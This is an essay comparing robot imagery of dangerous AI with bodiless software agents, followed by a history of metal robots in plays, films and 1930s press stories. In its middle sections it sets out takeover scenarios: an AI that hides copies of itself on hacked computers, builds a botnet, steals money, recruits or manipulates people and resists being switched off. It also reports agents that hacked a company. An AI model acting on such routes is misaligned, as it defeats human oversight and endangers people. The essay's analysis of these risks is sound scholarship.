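# Robot Bodies and Bodiless Software in Pictures of Dangerous AI

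## The robot picture and the questions it raises

Films, magazine covers and news illustrations often show dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) as a robot, usually a metal one in human shape. The best-known example comes from James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). After a tank truck explosion burns off the killer's human flesh, a steel skeleton with red eyes gets up and keeps hunting the heroine. By contrast, an AI agent of 2026, which a company might give an afternoon's programming work, consists of processes running on rented servers. It reads files, sends messages and runs commands, and a photograph could show only the warehouse full of computers where it runs.

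Some people who warn about AI object to the robot picture, the habit of showing AI, and especially dangerous AI, as a physical robot. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute complains about journalists who illustrate their articles with metal monsters, and argues that a dangerous AI would need only an internet connection, not a body. Judging this complaint requires a few definitions, because AI and robots are different things that are only sometimes combined in one machine.

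### Models, agents and robots

US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, repeats that wording. The definition doesn't require a body, since a program that turns down a loan application influences a real environment, just as a machine that lifts a crate does.

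The core of such a system is an AI model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction, classification or generation. Developers train a modern model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound instead of writing its rules by hand. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its many small processing units. These strengths, called weights, are numbers, so the finished model amounts to a very large file of numbers plus the code that does arithmetic with them.

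People usually use AI models through an AI system, which combines one or more models with other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system with a chat window, web access and content filters around its models. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. The surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model produces text that requests a tool, such as a file search. The scaffolding carries out the request and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A person may check each step, only the final result, or nothing.

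A robot, by contrast, has to move. The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators, such as motors, and a degree of autonomy, which travels, handles things or positions them. The draft of the next edition (ISO, 2025), dated December 2025 and listed by ISO as still in its enquiry phase, keeps this definition. It explains autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A mechanical arm steered remotely by a person therefore falls outside the definition, and the draft lists it among "robotic devices".

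Most of what counts as a robot looks nothing like a person. An arm bolted to a factory floor can be a robot, and so can a wheeled platform or a powered frame that a worker wears to reduce strain. Humanoid robots are one type among many. Under the draft's definition, a humanoid robot must have a body, a head and limbs, and must look and move like a human. The everyday sense is looser and covers any machine of roughly human form with a head, a torso and arms, even if it has wheels instead of legs.

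A robot also doesn't need AI in the modern sense. An industrial arm can repeat a programmed sequence of positions without a trained model. But ISO counts the control system, including its software, as part of the robot, and that system can include an AI model. A vision-language-action model, the type made for this purpose, takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and returns motor commands. If someone tells such a robot to put a cup in the sink, the model uses the instruction and the current image to compute a small movement of the joints. The camera then supplies a new image, from which the model computes the next movement. A software agent works in the same loop, but acts through a browser instead of motors. The computer that runs the model may be in the robot's chest or in another town.

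So some robots have no AI, and AI is much more often built without a robot than with one. Bengio and colleagues sort general-purpose AI into six types and give 38 examples. Six of the examples belong to the robotics and navigation type, and the others write, draw, make video, predict the structures of biological molecules or work as software agents. They chose the examples to illustrate the types, so the proportion doesn't measure how common each type is. AI without a robot is more common because developers have plenty of material from the internet, and most customers want more of the same kind, such as a summary, an image or working code. Developers can use that material and meet that demand without building a robot. It is also easier to add customers to an online service, since each one requires only some more computing time rather than another robot.

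Bodiless AI is software that runs on computers and acts through networks, messages and people who act on its behalf, with no robot body of its own. It still depends on chips, electricity and a building to keep them in, and someone can shut all of these down. But no particular object moves when it acts. Operators can run the same weights on many machines at once or move them from one site to another, so there is no single object to photograph, or to crush in a hydraulic press as the film's heroine does to the skeleton.

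### Misaligned AI and human-like AI

A robot can be dangerous because of a mechanical fault, such as a loose bolt, but people who warn of AI risk are usually worried about misaligned AI, which means an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. A system can have a goal in this sense whether or not it feels anything about it. For example, a chess program has the goal of winning in the sense that we can predict its moves well by assuming it plays to win.

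AI systems can develop unintended goals even when nobody wishes harm. Sometimes developers specify a target that is a poor measure of what they want. If they reward a customer-service agent for each complaint it closes, for example, it may learn to close complaints that nobody has dealt with. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that fits its training examples but generalises wrongly in new situations. An agent that learned to delete old files in a test environment, where old files were always rubbish, might go on deleting them in an archive.

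*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that reports of misaligned behaviour do not prove that present systems are conscious or evil. It adds that many of the worrying examples come from staged experiments, in which researchers give a model a goal and tools, then introduce a competing instruction or threaten to shut it down, and watch what it does.

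Bengio and colleagues leave open whose intentions count when judging whether an AI is aligned. They may be those of the developer, the user or society at large. A robot that shoots the people its owner tells it to shoot is dangerous, but it is aligned with its owner's intentions. A drawing of a robot with a rifle cannot show whether the robot is disobeying orders or following them, and the two problems would need quite different remedies.

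Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies it in prose, as language that attributes human capabilities and characteristics to AI systems. The robot picture tends to include both a human outline and a human mood, which the glare conveys. The robot and the mood can appear separately. A welding arm on a magazine cover would be a robot with no mood, and the sentence "the chatbot lost its temper" attributes a feeling to a machine without depicting a robot.

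The line between harmless description and anthropomorphism is harder to draw than critics of the robot picture sometimes allow, because technical terms also borrow from human life. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. Software could do this without feeling anything, so a writer who reports that an agent deceived its user is making a claim about behaviour that logs and tests could confirm or refute. Calling the agent spiteful adds a claim about its feelings, which logs don't record.

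### Three questions about the picture

Complaints about the robot picture, and defences of it, tend to run together three questions that have separate answers:

- Why do pictures of AI look as they do?
- Do they change what people believe?
- Do they fit the danger?

AI Myths' *AI = shiny humanoid robots*, a web page that collects bad illustrations of AI, moves easily from the question of whether a picture fits its article to the question of whether it misleads readers. Its examples include an article about AI in small businesses illustrated with R2-D2, the squat robot from *Star Wars*, and an article on AI and insurance illustrated with toy robots. The page objects that the AI in such articles is only software, and that chatbots have no hands and do not type. This objection about fit is sound as far as it goes. But the page also claims that such pictures mislead people about what AI is, and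 a mismatch between picture and article doesn't establish that. A reader may glance at R2-D2, gather that the article has to do with computers, and form no false belief. The page calls such pairings harmless in themselves but then finds something "quite misleading" in them.

Pictures that fit their subjects can also mislead readers. If many articles about armed robots each carried an accurate photograph of one, every picture would fit its article, but together they might still leave readers thinking that AI without a gun is nothing to worry about. Editors may choose robots because picture libraries offer plenty of them, and directors may choose them because an actor can't physically fight a server. Those reasons would explain why the pictures show robots, but not whether the pictures fit their subjects or do any harm.

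Fit is the hardest of these ideas to define, because it depends on what the picture is supposed to fit. The skull on a bottle of poison doesn't mean that the bottle contains bones. If readers likewise take the metal skeleton as an emblem for "dangerous machine", then the fact that chatbots have no hands is not a good objection to it. One would have to ask readers to find out whether they do. The danger also comes in several kinds. A misaligned agent loose on a company's network has no body to draw. An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack, does have a body, though seldom a face. Even the skeleton in the film takes its orders from a computer network, Skynet.

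### What kinds of evidence bear on them

Explaining why the pictures look as they do naturally starts with the people who made them. Scripts, production notes, interviews and back issues of magazines show what people drew and filmed, when, and sometimes what reasons they gave. Close readings of films show how a scene makes a machine frightening, for example through the position of the camera or what the audience hears before it sees anything. These sources reveal more about makers than about audiences. A critic can show that a red light in the dark works as a threat within a film without knowing whether it changed anyone's opinion of computers. Viewers' habits of perception may also be part of the explanation. Laboratory experiments help here, especially those that test when people judge from a face or a movement that something acts on purpose.

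To find out how common the robot picture is, researchers can use content analysis, which means recording what each image in a sample contains, by categories fixed in a codebook. The result depends heavily on how they draw the sample. AI Myths cites Beth Singler's collection of 79 pictures in which a human hand meets a robot's, and an analysis by Anne Trouillet Rogers and Lisa Talia Moretti of more than 1,000 images depicting AI. Singler's collection can show what sort of hands such pictures contain, but not what share of AI pictures have hands in them, because she chose the pictures for their hands. Estimating that share requires images gathered without regard to what they show, such as every illustration that a set of newspapers printed with its AI stories over a year. Even a perfect count of published images wouldn't show what readers noticed in them.

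To learn whether pictures change beliefs, researchers have to vary the picture and keep everything else the same. Hou and colleagues did this with words. With 815 participants, they compared how views of AI changed among people who read passages with anthropomorphic language and people who read passages without it. They ran the comparison for two technologies, large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and recommendation systems. In a separate condition, they used a text that discussed the dangers of AI outright, to help show whether any text could change the answers if anthropomorphic wording did not. An experiment of this design supports conclusions about cause that a survey can't. If a survey showed that people who have seen *The Terminator* fear AI more, the explanation might be that fearful people like the film. The experiment is narrow, though, because it tested the effect of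 a few minutes' reading rather than of pictures or thirty years of films.

Evidence about fit has to come from machines. One source is records of what companies have deployed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the technical capabilities, autonomy and safety of 30 highly agentic and widely used products. Production and sales figures can provide similar evidence for robots. Another source is reports of incidents in which an AI system did damage or nearly did. A recent example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to work out how its agents had come to hack another company. They depended on OpenAI for access, and it could redact their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they flag.

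Incident records have gaps that matter for judging the robot picture. They include only what somebody noticed and then chose or had to disclose, and a quiet fraud by software is easier to miss than a robot arm that breaks a man's ribs. They also reflect which machines are in use. If a hundred thousand software agents are at work for every humanoid robot, most incidents will involve software even if the robots are more dangerous, so a useful comparison has to account for the number of machines of each kind. And the warnings that started the quarrel over the skeleton mostly concern AI more capable than any that exists yet. Such systems have no incident record, so people can only argue about what they could do and what they would need in order to do it.

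## The argument that dangerous AI needs no body, and the replies

Many of the people who object to the metal skeleton are worried about AI, but think the picture misrepresents the danger. The Future of Life Institute finds up to three mistakes in the usual newspaper story about a robot uprising: that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, on their turning evil, or on their being robots. A driverless car that hits someone does the same damage whether or not it feels anything, and people can flood an anthill to build a dam without hating ants. The institute argues that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals could do harm without a robot body, because it could make money, invent weapons and manipulate leaders over an internet connection. It could also pay people to do any physical work, or trick them into doing it.

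The philosopher Toby Ord gives a fuller version of the argument in his book *The Precipice*, which Nautilus excerpted as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He blames Hollywood and the media for the belief that an AI would need robots to seize control. He grants that without robots a system can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but replies that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained control of large parts of the world by using words to get others to fight for them.

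### From an internet connection to power

Ord then describes one possible route to power. He offers it as a lower bound, since a mind cleverer than ours might find better ones. The AI gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on badly secured computers. It takes over millions more machines to form a botnet, a network of hacked computers under one controller. It robs the bank accounts it finds there, then uses the money, blackmail or propaganda to recruit people. By this point it is as powerful as a rich criminal organisation and much harder to destroy. Finally it uses that position to take control of humanity, perhaps by improving its own intelligence, developing new weapons or manipulating the leaders of major powers.

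The story assumes an AI that surpasses people in almost every domain and has a reason to want control. The reason Ord gives is that a system built to maximise reward would get less of it if someone switched it off, so it would try to prevent that and hide the attempt. Whether anyone will build such a system is a larger dispute. But even if someone does, the evidence supports some steps in the story much better than others.

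Internet access is the easiest part of the argument to accept. In 2020 Ord wrote that no existing system could do any of the things he described. By 2026 AI agents were online, and those METR investigated had hacked another company.

An AI would find it harder to run copies of itself than to store them. Ord is right that no government could erase every hard drive that might hold a backup. But a backup can't do anything until it runs, and the largest models need many specialised chips working together, which a hacked office computer doesn't have. The AI would have to steal computing time in data centres, where whoever pays the bill might notice. Or it could compress itself into a smaller model, but it would probably lose some of the ability that made it dangerous.

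Ord points out that human criminals have already obtained money and recruited people using only the internet. This is good evidence that neither requires physical presence. It is weaker evidence that one system could do both and keep going, because police catch some of those criminals and banks learn from the rest. The Future of Life Institute suggests that an AI might outsmart the financial markets, but that depends on how far it could beat existing traders, who also use computers.

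People take the robot's place in this argument, so it depends heavily on whether they would help. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think they would. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the thesis of their 2025 book is that by default people will lose control of any superhuman AI they build. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares an AI on a server to a crime boss who runs his empire from prison. But a jailed boss usually has associates outside who already know and fear him, while an AI might have to start with strangers.

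Yudkowsky and Soares also give two real cases. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model that tended to flatter people, large numbers of users demanded it back. Another language model caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. These cases show that text from software can get people to act, even when the system isn't trying to mobilise them. But signing a protest or going to a parade carries little risk, and some of Ord's recruits would be risking prison. The argument is more plausible for helpers who don't know what they are helping with, such as a technician who fills a routine order and posts the parcel, because they take no risk that they know of.

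The final step, from criminal wealth to control of the world, has the least evidence behind it. According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The Future of Life Institute argues that humans control tigers because we are smarter, not because we are stronger. This is true, but our ancestors applied their intelligence by making spears and fences with their hands, so the comparison can't show that intelligence would be enough without hands.

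In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues hypothesised that AI could not conclusively threaten human extinction, then tried to prove themselves wrong. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But they thought a combination of engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone, and that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

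Vermeer's team argued that to carry out any such plan, an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control key physical systems such as chemical plants, get human help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support after society began to collapse. None of this requires a humanlike robot, but an AI with no machines to work for it would have serious difficulty operating without people.

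### Power stations, chips and repairs

In a blog post, the research group AI Impacts responds to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that losing a conflict with a powerful AI might look like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. The group argues that if this happened in something like today's world, the AI would probably have doomed itself, because people run the power stations and replace the parts that break. The group estimates that the chips that run AI models last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, and much of the knowledge involved is in engineers' heads.

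A clever enough AI might learn to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that it couldn't be confident without practising, and that people would notice an AI practising semiconductor manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI might force or persuade the existing engineers to carry on, but there are many of them across the world. Or it might not care about surviving, but then it may have no long-term goals, which would also weaken the usual reason for expecting it to seize power.

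One commenter complains that the post doesn't try to solve these problems from the AI's side. The complaint has some merit. If chips last five years, an AI that outlived us wouldn't need a working chip factory in the first week. But it would need electricity that week, and people or machines to keep the grid running.

An AI that wanted control could leave the engineers at their jobs, just as a dictator relies on other people to maintain his power stations. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, distinguishes gaining power from being able to keep it without people. Her milestone is a population of AI systems, with its supporting machinery, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to repair the grid and the buildings, and eventually to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch them into chips. Cotra says that AI clearly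 lacks these abilities today, but she thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. So the objection about power stations counts much more against sudden extinction than against loss of control.

Nobody knows how long AI will go on needing humans, and informed estimates differ widely. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years. He doubts that robot hands are close to human ones, and he thinks the cost of repairs matters as much as what the robots can do. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there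 to do the last one per cent of the work that its machines can't. Cotra thinks that robots' minds hold them back more than their bodies do. She adds that a very intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

They agree more about an intermediate stage, in which an AI does the thinking and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track that number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI would need to coerce or win over only a small group.

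Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people's usefulness to an AI to protect them for long. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they argue that humans would only slow a superintelligence down, and point out that a chess program plays worse with a human partner than it does alone. But chess requires no physical work, so the example doesn't help with Lee's cables, which somebody has to pull through a crawl space. Their better answer is that a capable AI could hack into robots, or that companies might put it in charge of them. They also suggest that it might need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. In *Wouldn’t AI only care about the digital realm?*, they reject the idea that a digital world exists apart from its physical infrastructure. So two of the best-known defenders of the no-body argument claim only that an AI could start without a body and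 get whatever physical means it needed later.

A hostile AI could do harm more easily if robots became common. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that a software update might one day make millions of robots serve such an AI. Their robots include driverless cars and drones, and in one scenario vehicles and drones carry explosives to the fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. This is compatible with Ord's view, since a danger can exist without robots and still be worse with them. A personal essay, *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, does contradict him, arguing that robots make the difference between human autonomy and total AI control.

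### What the *Terminator* comparison compares

Much of the dispute over *The Terminator* is about the AI's motive rather than whether it needs a body. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* that AI risk doesn't look much like the film. She thought science fiction had damaged work on the problem, because people hear about AI risk, imagine robots that hate humanity and arrive with guns, opposed by a lone time traveller, and then dismiss the whole subject as ridiculous.

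The pseudonymous writer skluug answered her in the 2022 essay "AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not". Skluug argues that AI is worrying because people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. The film includes both elements, without the hatred that critics attribute to it. A character explains that the computer network Skynet saw all people as a threat. In the sequel, Skynet fights back when its operators try to shut it down. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals can favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. Ord's AI resists being switched off for much the same reason.

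On motive, skluug has the stronger argument, at least for the lines the essay quotes. Neither Skynet nor the Future of Life Institute's dam-builder needs to feel malice, though Skynet kills people because they might stop it, while the dam-builder kills ants because they are in the way.

skluug's essay concedes that the time travel is unrealistic and that the film has no real superintelligence, since the war between people and machines is roughly a fair one. It concludes that the real risk might be worse than *The Terminator*. It also criticizes a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which said an AI disaster would be creepier than the film. Matthews drew one of his scenarios from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written about AI systems seeking influence. Matthews took this to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that he had meant to include control of the military, and that this scenario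 really was more like *The Terminator*. A commenter under the essay, evidently Matthews, admits that he hadn't seen the film for a while.

In the essay, skluug says little in defence of the metal bodies. Piper mostly lists what the audience sees, such as robots, guns and a time traveller, along with the hatred she thinks drives the robots. skluug defends other features, namely a powerful AI with its own goals, a reason to fight and a war that nearly wipes people out. An editor could accept the whole essay and still decide the skeleton is a poor picture of the danger. Piper and skluug still disagree about tactics. Piper fears the comparison makes the subject sound silly, while skluug thinks denying it is dishonest, and also confusing if the speaker then describes machines exterminating humanity.

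### The people left out of the picture

A different criticism would apply even if no AI ever threatened anyone's survival. In *Better Images of AI*, a guide for people who choose or make illustrations, Dihal and Duarte (2023) argue that pictures of sentient robots "mask the accountability" of the humans who develop the technology. A figure that seems to have free will looks like the one to blame. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, and a newspaper illustrates the story with a robot in a judge's wig. The picture leaves out the bank that bought the software, the company that sold it and the manager who decided nobody needed to check the results. Dihal and Duarte recommend showing people working with AI instead.

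Their guide draws on a year of roundtables and workshops with more than 100 experts, including journalists, artists and technologists, so it is good evidence of what such people dislike about the pictures. It isn't evidence that readers blame companies less after seeing a robot. Chubb and Çetin object to the Terminator pictures that accompanied a Google employee's claim that the company's LaMDA system was sentient. They make the accountability point in almost the same words as the guide, but they advise the same project, so theirs isn't an independent finding. AI Myths contains related complaints about stereotypes. For example, every human hand in Beth Singler's collection of hand pictures was white, and all but one were male.

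These critics and the Future of Life Institute would reject many of the same pictures, but some of the critics would also reject the institute's argument. Dihal and Duarte say that thoughtful-looking robots encourage unrealistic expectations of imminent superintelligence and distract from present harms. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* goes further, drawing on the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment. He reasons that if intelligence alone brought control over the world, people with exceptionally high IQs would have far more control than they do. This contradicts the last step of Ord's argument. The page's claim that only narrow AI exists, built for single tasks, is outdated now that one model can write code, draw and run errands online.

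Still, the accountability criticism doesn't depend on these doubts. If a company trained an AI that escaped and did what Ord describes, the company would be responsible, and a picture of a lone villain would hide that whether the villain was made of metal or glowing code.

### Facts that could settle some of this

Some of these disagreements depend on facts that people could find out. One is whether software can get strangers to do consequential work for it, knowingly or not, and how often it fails or gets caught. Another is whether AI systems can copy themselves and keep running on machines that nobody gave them. Researchers could also estimate how many people are needed to keep AI running, if someone did the mapping that Cotra wants, and how fast robots are replacing those people. It is much harder to check whether superhuman intelligence would bring control over the world, because nobody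 has a superhuman AI to observe.

The disputes about pictures depend on how audiences react. Piper's worry is justified only if people dismiss AI risk because it reminds them of the film, and skluug's advice works only if the comparison makes them take the risk more seriously. Dihal and Duarte are right about accountability only if readers who see the robot judge are less likely to blame the bank.

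## Film and magazine archives: how the metal robot became a villain

Film-makers and illustrators portrayed metal men as villains decades before AI existed, so the explanation for the robot picture begins with old plays, films and magazines. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play that the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920, but his robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal.

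### Čapek's robots and what they wore

In the play, a company on a remote island manufactures robot workers and ships them around the world. *Prove You're Not a Robot* (Bolton, 2024) quotes the scene in which the manager offers a visitor a tour of the factory, with its vats that each hold enough batter for a thousand robots, mills that spin nerves and intestines, and an assembly line. The robots look so human that the visitor mistakes the company's directors for robots. Robots do the world's work and fight its wars until they organise a revolt and kill everyone except a builder who works with his hands. No human orders the revolt. One of its leaders, Radius, has read history in the factory library and concluded that being human requires slaughter and domination.

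Čapek's brother Josef, who had suggested the word "robot", designed the costumes for the official premiere in Prague in January 1921. According to *85 let Čapkových Robotů a jejich proměn* (Horáková 2006), a Czech study of how the character changed, he put the robots in blue factory overalls. Only the actors' stiff faces and jerky movements showed that they weren't playing people. An amateur company had performed the play three weeks earlier, but no pictures of that production survive, so we don't know what its robots wore.

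When the play opened in New York in October 1922, the robots still wore cloth. In his review, *In the New York Theaters* (1922), the critic Heywood Broun recalled ten or twelve actors in blue uniforms who seemed like millions. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012), a labour history of the robot, instead describes grey tops and black trousers. Broun had seen the show, and a black-and-white photograph couldn't settle the colour. But Broun also told his readers that "a Robot is a mechanical man", so at least one prominent critic was describing the robots as machines while the actors still wore uniforms.

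The mistake was easy to make, because the manager in the play compares making a robot to making a petrol engine, and the factory scraps robots that stop working. Costumes gradually came to match Broun's description. Higbie describes a one-piece suit in the London production of 1923 that suggested metal without being clearly mechanical. Horáková dates the first tin robot on stage to a Paris production of March 1924. The robots in a 1929 New York production had riveted helmets, and those in a 1938 BBC television version had angular metal headgear and shoulder pads.

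Čapek hated the metal robot. A recent Moscow film in which mechanical robots trampled the world finally provoked him to protest in a 1935 newspaper column, published in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (1996). He explained that he had been thinking of chemistry rather than engineering. Although he had written the most famous robot revolt, he rejected "with outright horror" the idea that machines could replace people, or that love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. He also admitted that he had lost the argument, because the public believed in machines more than it believed in life.

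Horáková offers a different explanation, based on where people saw the play. She argues that Europeans took the robot as a metaphor for human beings reduced to machines, while Americans saw a descendant of Frankenstein's monster and a promise of adventure. The American production played down the characters' symbolic names, which may have encouraged the American reading. She also suggests that English speakers heard the verb "to rob" in "robot", but this is a guess. The Paris production doesn't fit the division between continents very well, and she calls it a paradox.

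### Metal men who took orders

Stage designers who wanted a metal robot had plenty of models. In Georges Méliès's film *Gugusse et l'Automate* (1897), which lasts about 45 seconds, a clown automaton moves when someone turns a crank. It hits a man with a stick, and he smashes it with a mallet. Around 1905, theatres in America and Europe exhibited Enigmarelle, a supposed automaton with a man inside, which rode a bicycle and wrote its name on a blackboard.

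*The Master Mystery*, a 15-part serial that began in November 1918, starred the escape artist Harry Houdini as a government agent investigating a powerful cartel. His most conspicuous opponent is the Automaton, a bulky iron figure that protects the cartel. A photograph in the novelisation, Reeve and Grey's *The Master Mystery* (1919), is captioned "the automaton, the iron terror". The last three episodes are lost, so SF Encyclopedia's entry "The Master Mystery" relies on the novelisation for the ending. There, an inventor called Dr Q explains that he thought of the iron giant after a shipwreck drove him mad. The final episode was subtitled "Unmasking of the Automaton", which suggests that the Automaton was a man in a suit rather than a machine with a mind.

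The French comedian André Deed made *L'uomo meccanico* ("The Mechanical Man") for an Italian studio in 1920, and it came out in 1921. Criminals led by a woman called Mado obtain the plans for a huge metal man and use it to commit crimes by remote control. The machine is much stronger than the people around it, but it has no aims of its own. Eventually a second mechanical man fights it. Only about 26 of the film's roughly 80 minutes survive, from a Portuguese-language print in a Brazilian archive, so any description of the whole film relies a good deal on other records.

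The robot in Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) is slimmer and more obviously female than Mado's giant, with a smooth metal face and a body like polished armour. The city's ruler tells its inventor, Rotwang, to make it look like Maria, a young woman the workers trust, so that it can discredit her. Rotwang obeys, but secretly uses the robot against the ruler as well. Disguised as Maria, it incites the workers to wreck the machines that keep their homes from flooding. When they burn it at the stake, the metal shows again. The robot seems to enjoy the riot, which gives it more personality than the giant, but it is still carrying out Rotwang's revenge.

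Distributors shortened Lang's *Metropolis* soon after its premiere. The American version removed Hel, the dead woman whom both Rotwang and the ruler had loved, and with her much of Rotwang's reason for building the robot and wanting to ruin the city. About a quarter of the film was missing until a longer print turned up in Buenos Aires in 2008, so for eighty years critics everywhere had to interpret an incomplete version.

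Even complete films seldom show why their makers chose a metal man. In *Replications* (1995), the film historian J. P. Telotte interprets screen robots as a way of thinking about artificial copies of ourselves. This reading suits *Metropolis*, where a robot takes on a woman's appearance. It explains less about *The Master Mystery*, which may have an iron giant mainly because Houdini needed something formidable to escape from. Historians need letters, contracts or production notes to tell which motive mattered.

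In these films the danger comes from a person with a machine, or perhaps from a person dressed as a machine. The rebels in the play *R.U.R.* decide for themselves, but they aren't metal. The rebellious metal villain combines the body from the films with the revolt from the play. The idea wasn't wholly new, since in 1899 Ambrose Bierce had published "Moxon's Master", about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. But by the early 1930s a newspaper reader could find the same idea reported as news.

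### Robots on show

People could also see metal robots in person. W. H. Richards and Alan Reffell built one called Eric for a London exhibition in 1928, and it went to New York the following January. Higbie describes a human-sized body like a suit of armour, which could stand, sit and answer questions. Its chest bore the title of Čapek's play, "R.U.R.", although Čapek disliked this type of machine.

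Some machines that people called robots had no such body. In 1927 Westinghouse presented Televox, a device that worked electrical switches remotely in response to a voice. The *New York Times* called it an "Electrical Man", and an electricians' union journal printed a mock interview with "Mr. Televox" beside a crude drawing of a mechanical man.

In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians spent more than $500,000 on a campaign against recorded music in cinemas, according to Slate's *A Robot Has Shot Its Master* (2011). In one advertisement, the union complained that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied all the music for thousands of theatres. Recorded music has no body, but the union's illustrators drew it as a menacing metal man. The threat was that one performance could be copied endlessly, which is hard to draw, whereas anyone could understand a robot taking a violinist's place. Editors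 have much the same difficulty when they illustrate articles about software.

Higbie connects the metal robot to fears about jobs like these. He argues that the robot stood for workers who might revolt in the early 1920s, and came to stand for the machine that replaced them during the Depression. In 1933 the *New York Times* described this change, remarking that the robot had once meant men reduced to machines but now meant machines raised almost to humanity. Dustin Abnet's *The American Robot* (2020) also traces arguments about race and gender through the figure. Higbie describes a 1926 General Electric advertisement that called electric motors "America's slaves" and showed a dark-skinned man carrying a heavy load.

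The advertisements are good evidence that people used the robot to talk about unemployment. They can't show that unemployment first made the robot metal, because Broun, Deed and the Paris production all came before the Depression. Not everyone out of work blamed machines, either. Virginia Postrel, in a book cited by Gizmodo Australia, put the share of jobless Americans who blamed automation at about 25 per cent by the end of the Depression. The mechanical man could also be a joke. In 1934 the boxer Jack Dempsey boasted in *Modern Mechanix* that he could tear any robot apart bolt by bolt.

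### Did Alpha shoot its inventor?

In the autumn of 1932, newspapers across the United States reported that a robot called Alpha had shot its maker, the British inventor Harry May. He had supposedly invited friends to watch Alpha fire at a target, but while his back was turned, the two-ton machine rose from its chair, pointed the gun and shot him in the hand. Many papers quoted him as saying that he had always felt it would turn on him some day.

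None of this happened as reported. Slate concludes that the gun went off by accident while May was putting it in the robot's hand, and that he suffered a minor burn. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* found this milder version in only one newspaper, which described May loading a cartridge. Even that article ran under a headline about a robot shooting its maker. The correction therefore also rests on press reports, but it is far more believable, because guns do go off by accident and a 1932 machine couldn't decide to kill anyone.

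May's public demonstrations also make the dramatic version unlikely. When Alpha appeared at Macy's department store in New York in 1934, Time's *Science* described a chromium-plated figure 6 feet 4 inches tall, seated on a platform with its feet bolted to the floor. May told the magazine that circuits inside responded to changes in the pitch of a voice. *Alpha* (2013), a web page on the history of robot-building, dismisses this as showman's jargon and concludes that a hidden assistant almost certainly worked the machine. That is a judgement about the technology of the time, not a witness's report, but if it is right, Alpha was another machine controlled by a person.

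Slate quotes two editorials as signs of public dread, one from a Louisiana newspaper on 27 September and the other by the journalist Bruce Catton in an Ohio paper the next day. But the passage that Gizmodo's *Our Dread of Robots (1932)* quotes from the Louisiana editorial is nearly identical to the one Slate quotes from Catton, so both papers had probably printed the same syndicated column. Someone searching newspaper archives could easily mistake one columnist's fear for that of two editors. Even a hundred reprints would show only that editors thought the story would interest readers, and perhaps that they needed to fill space.

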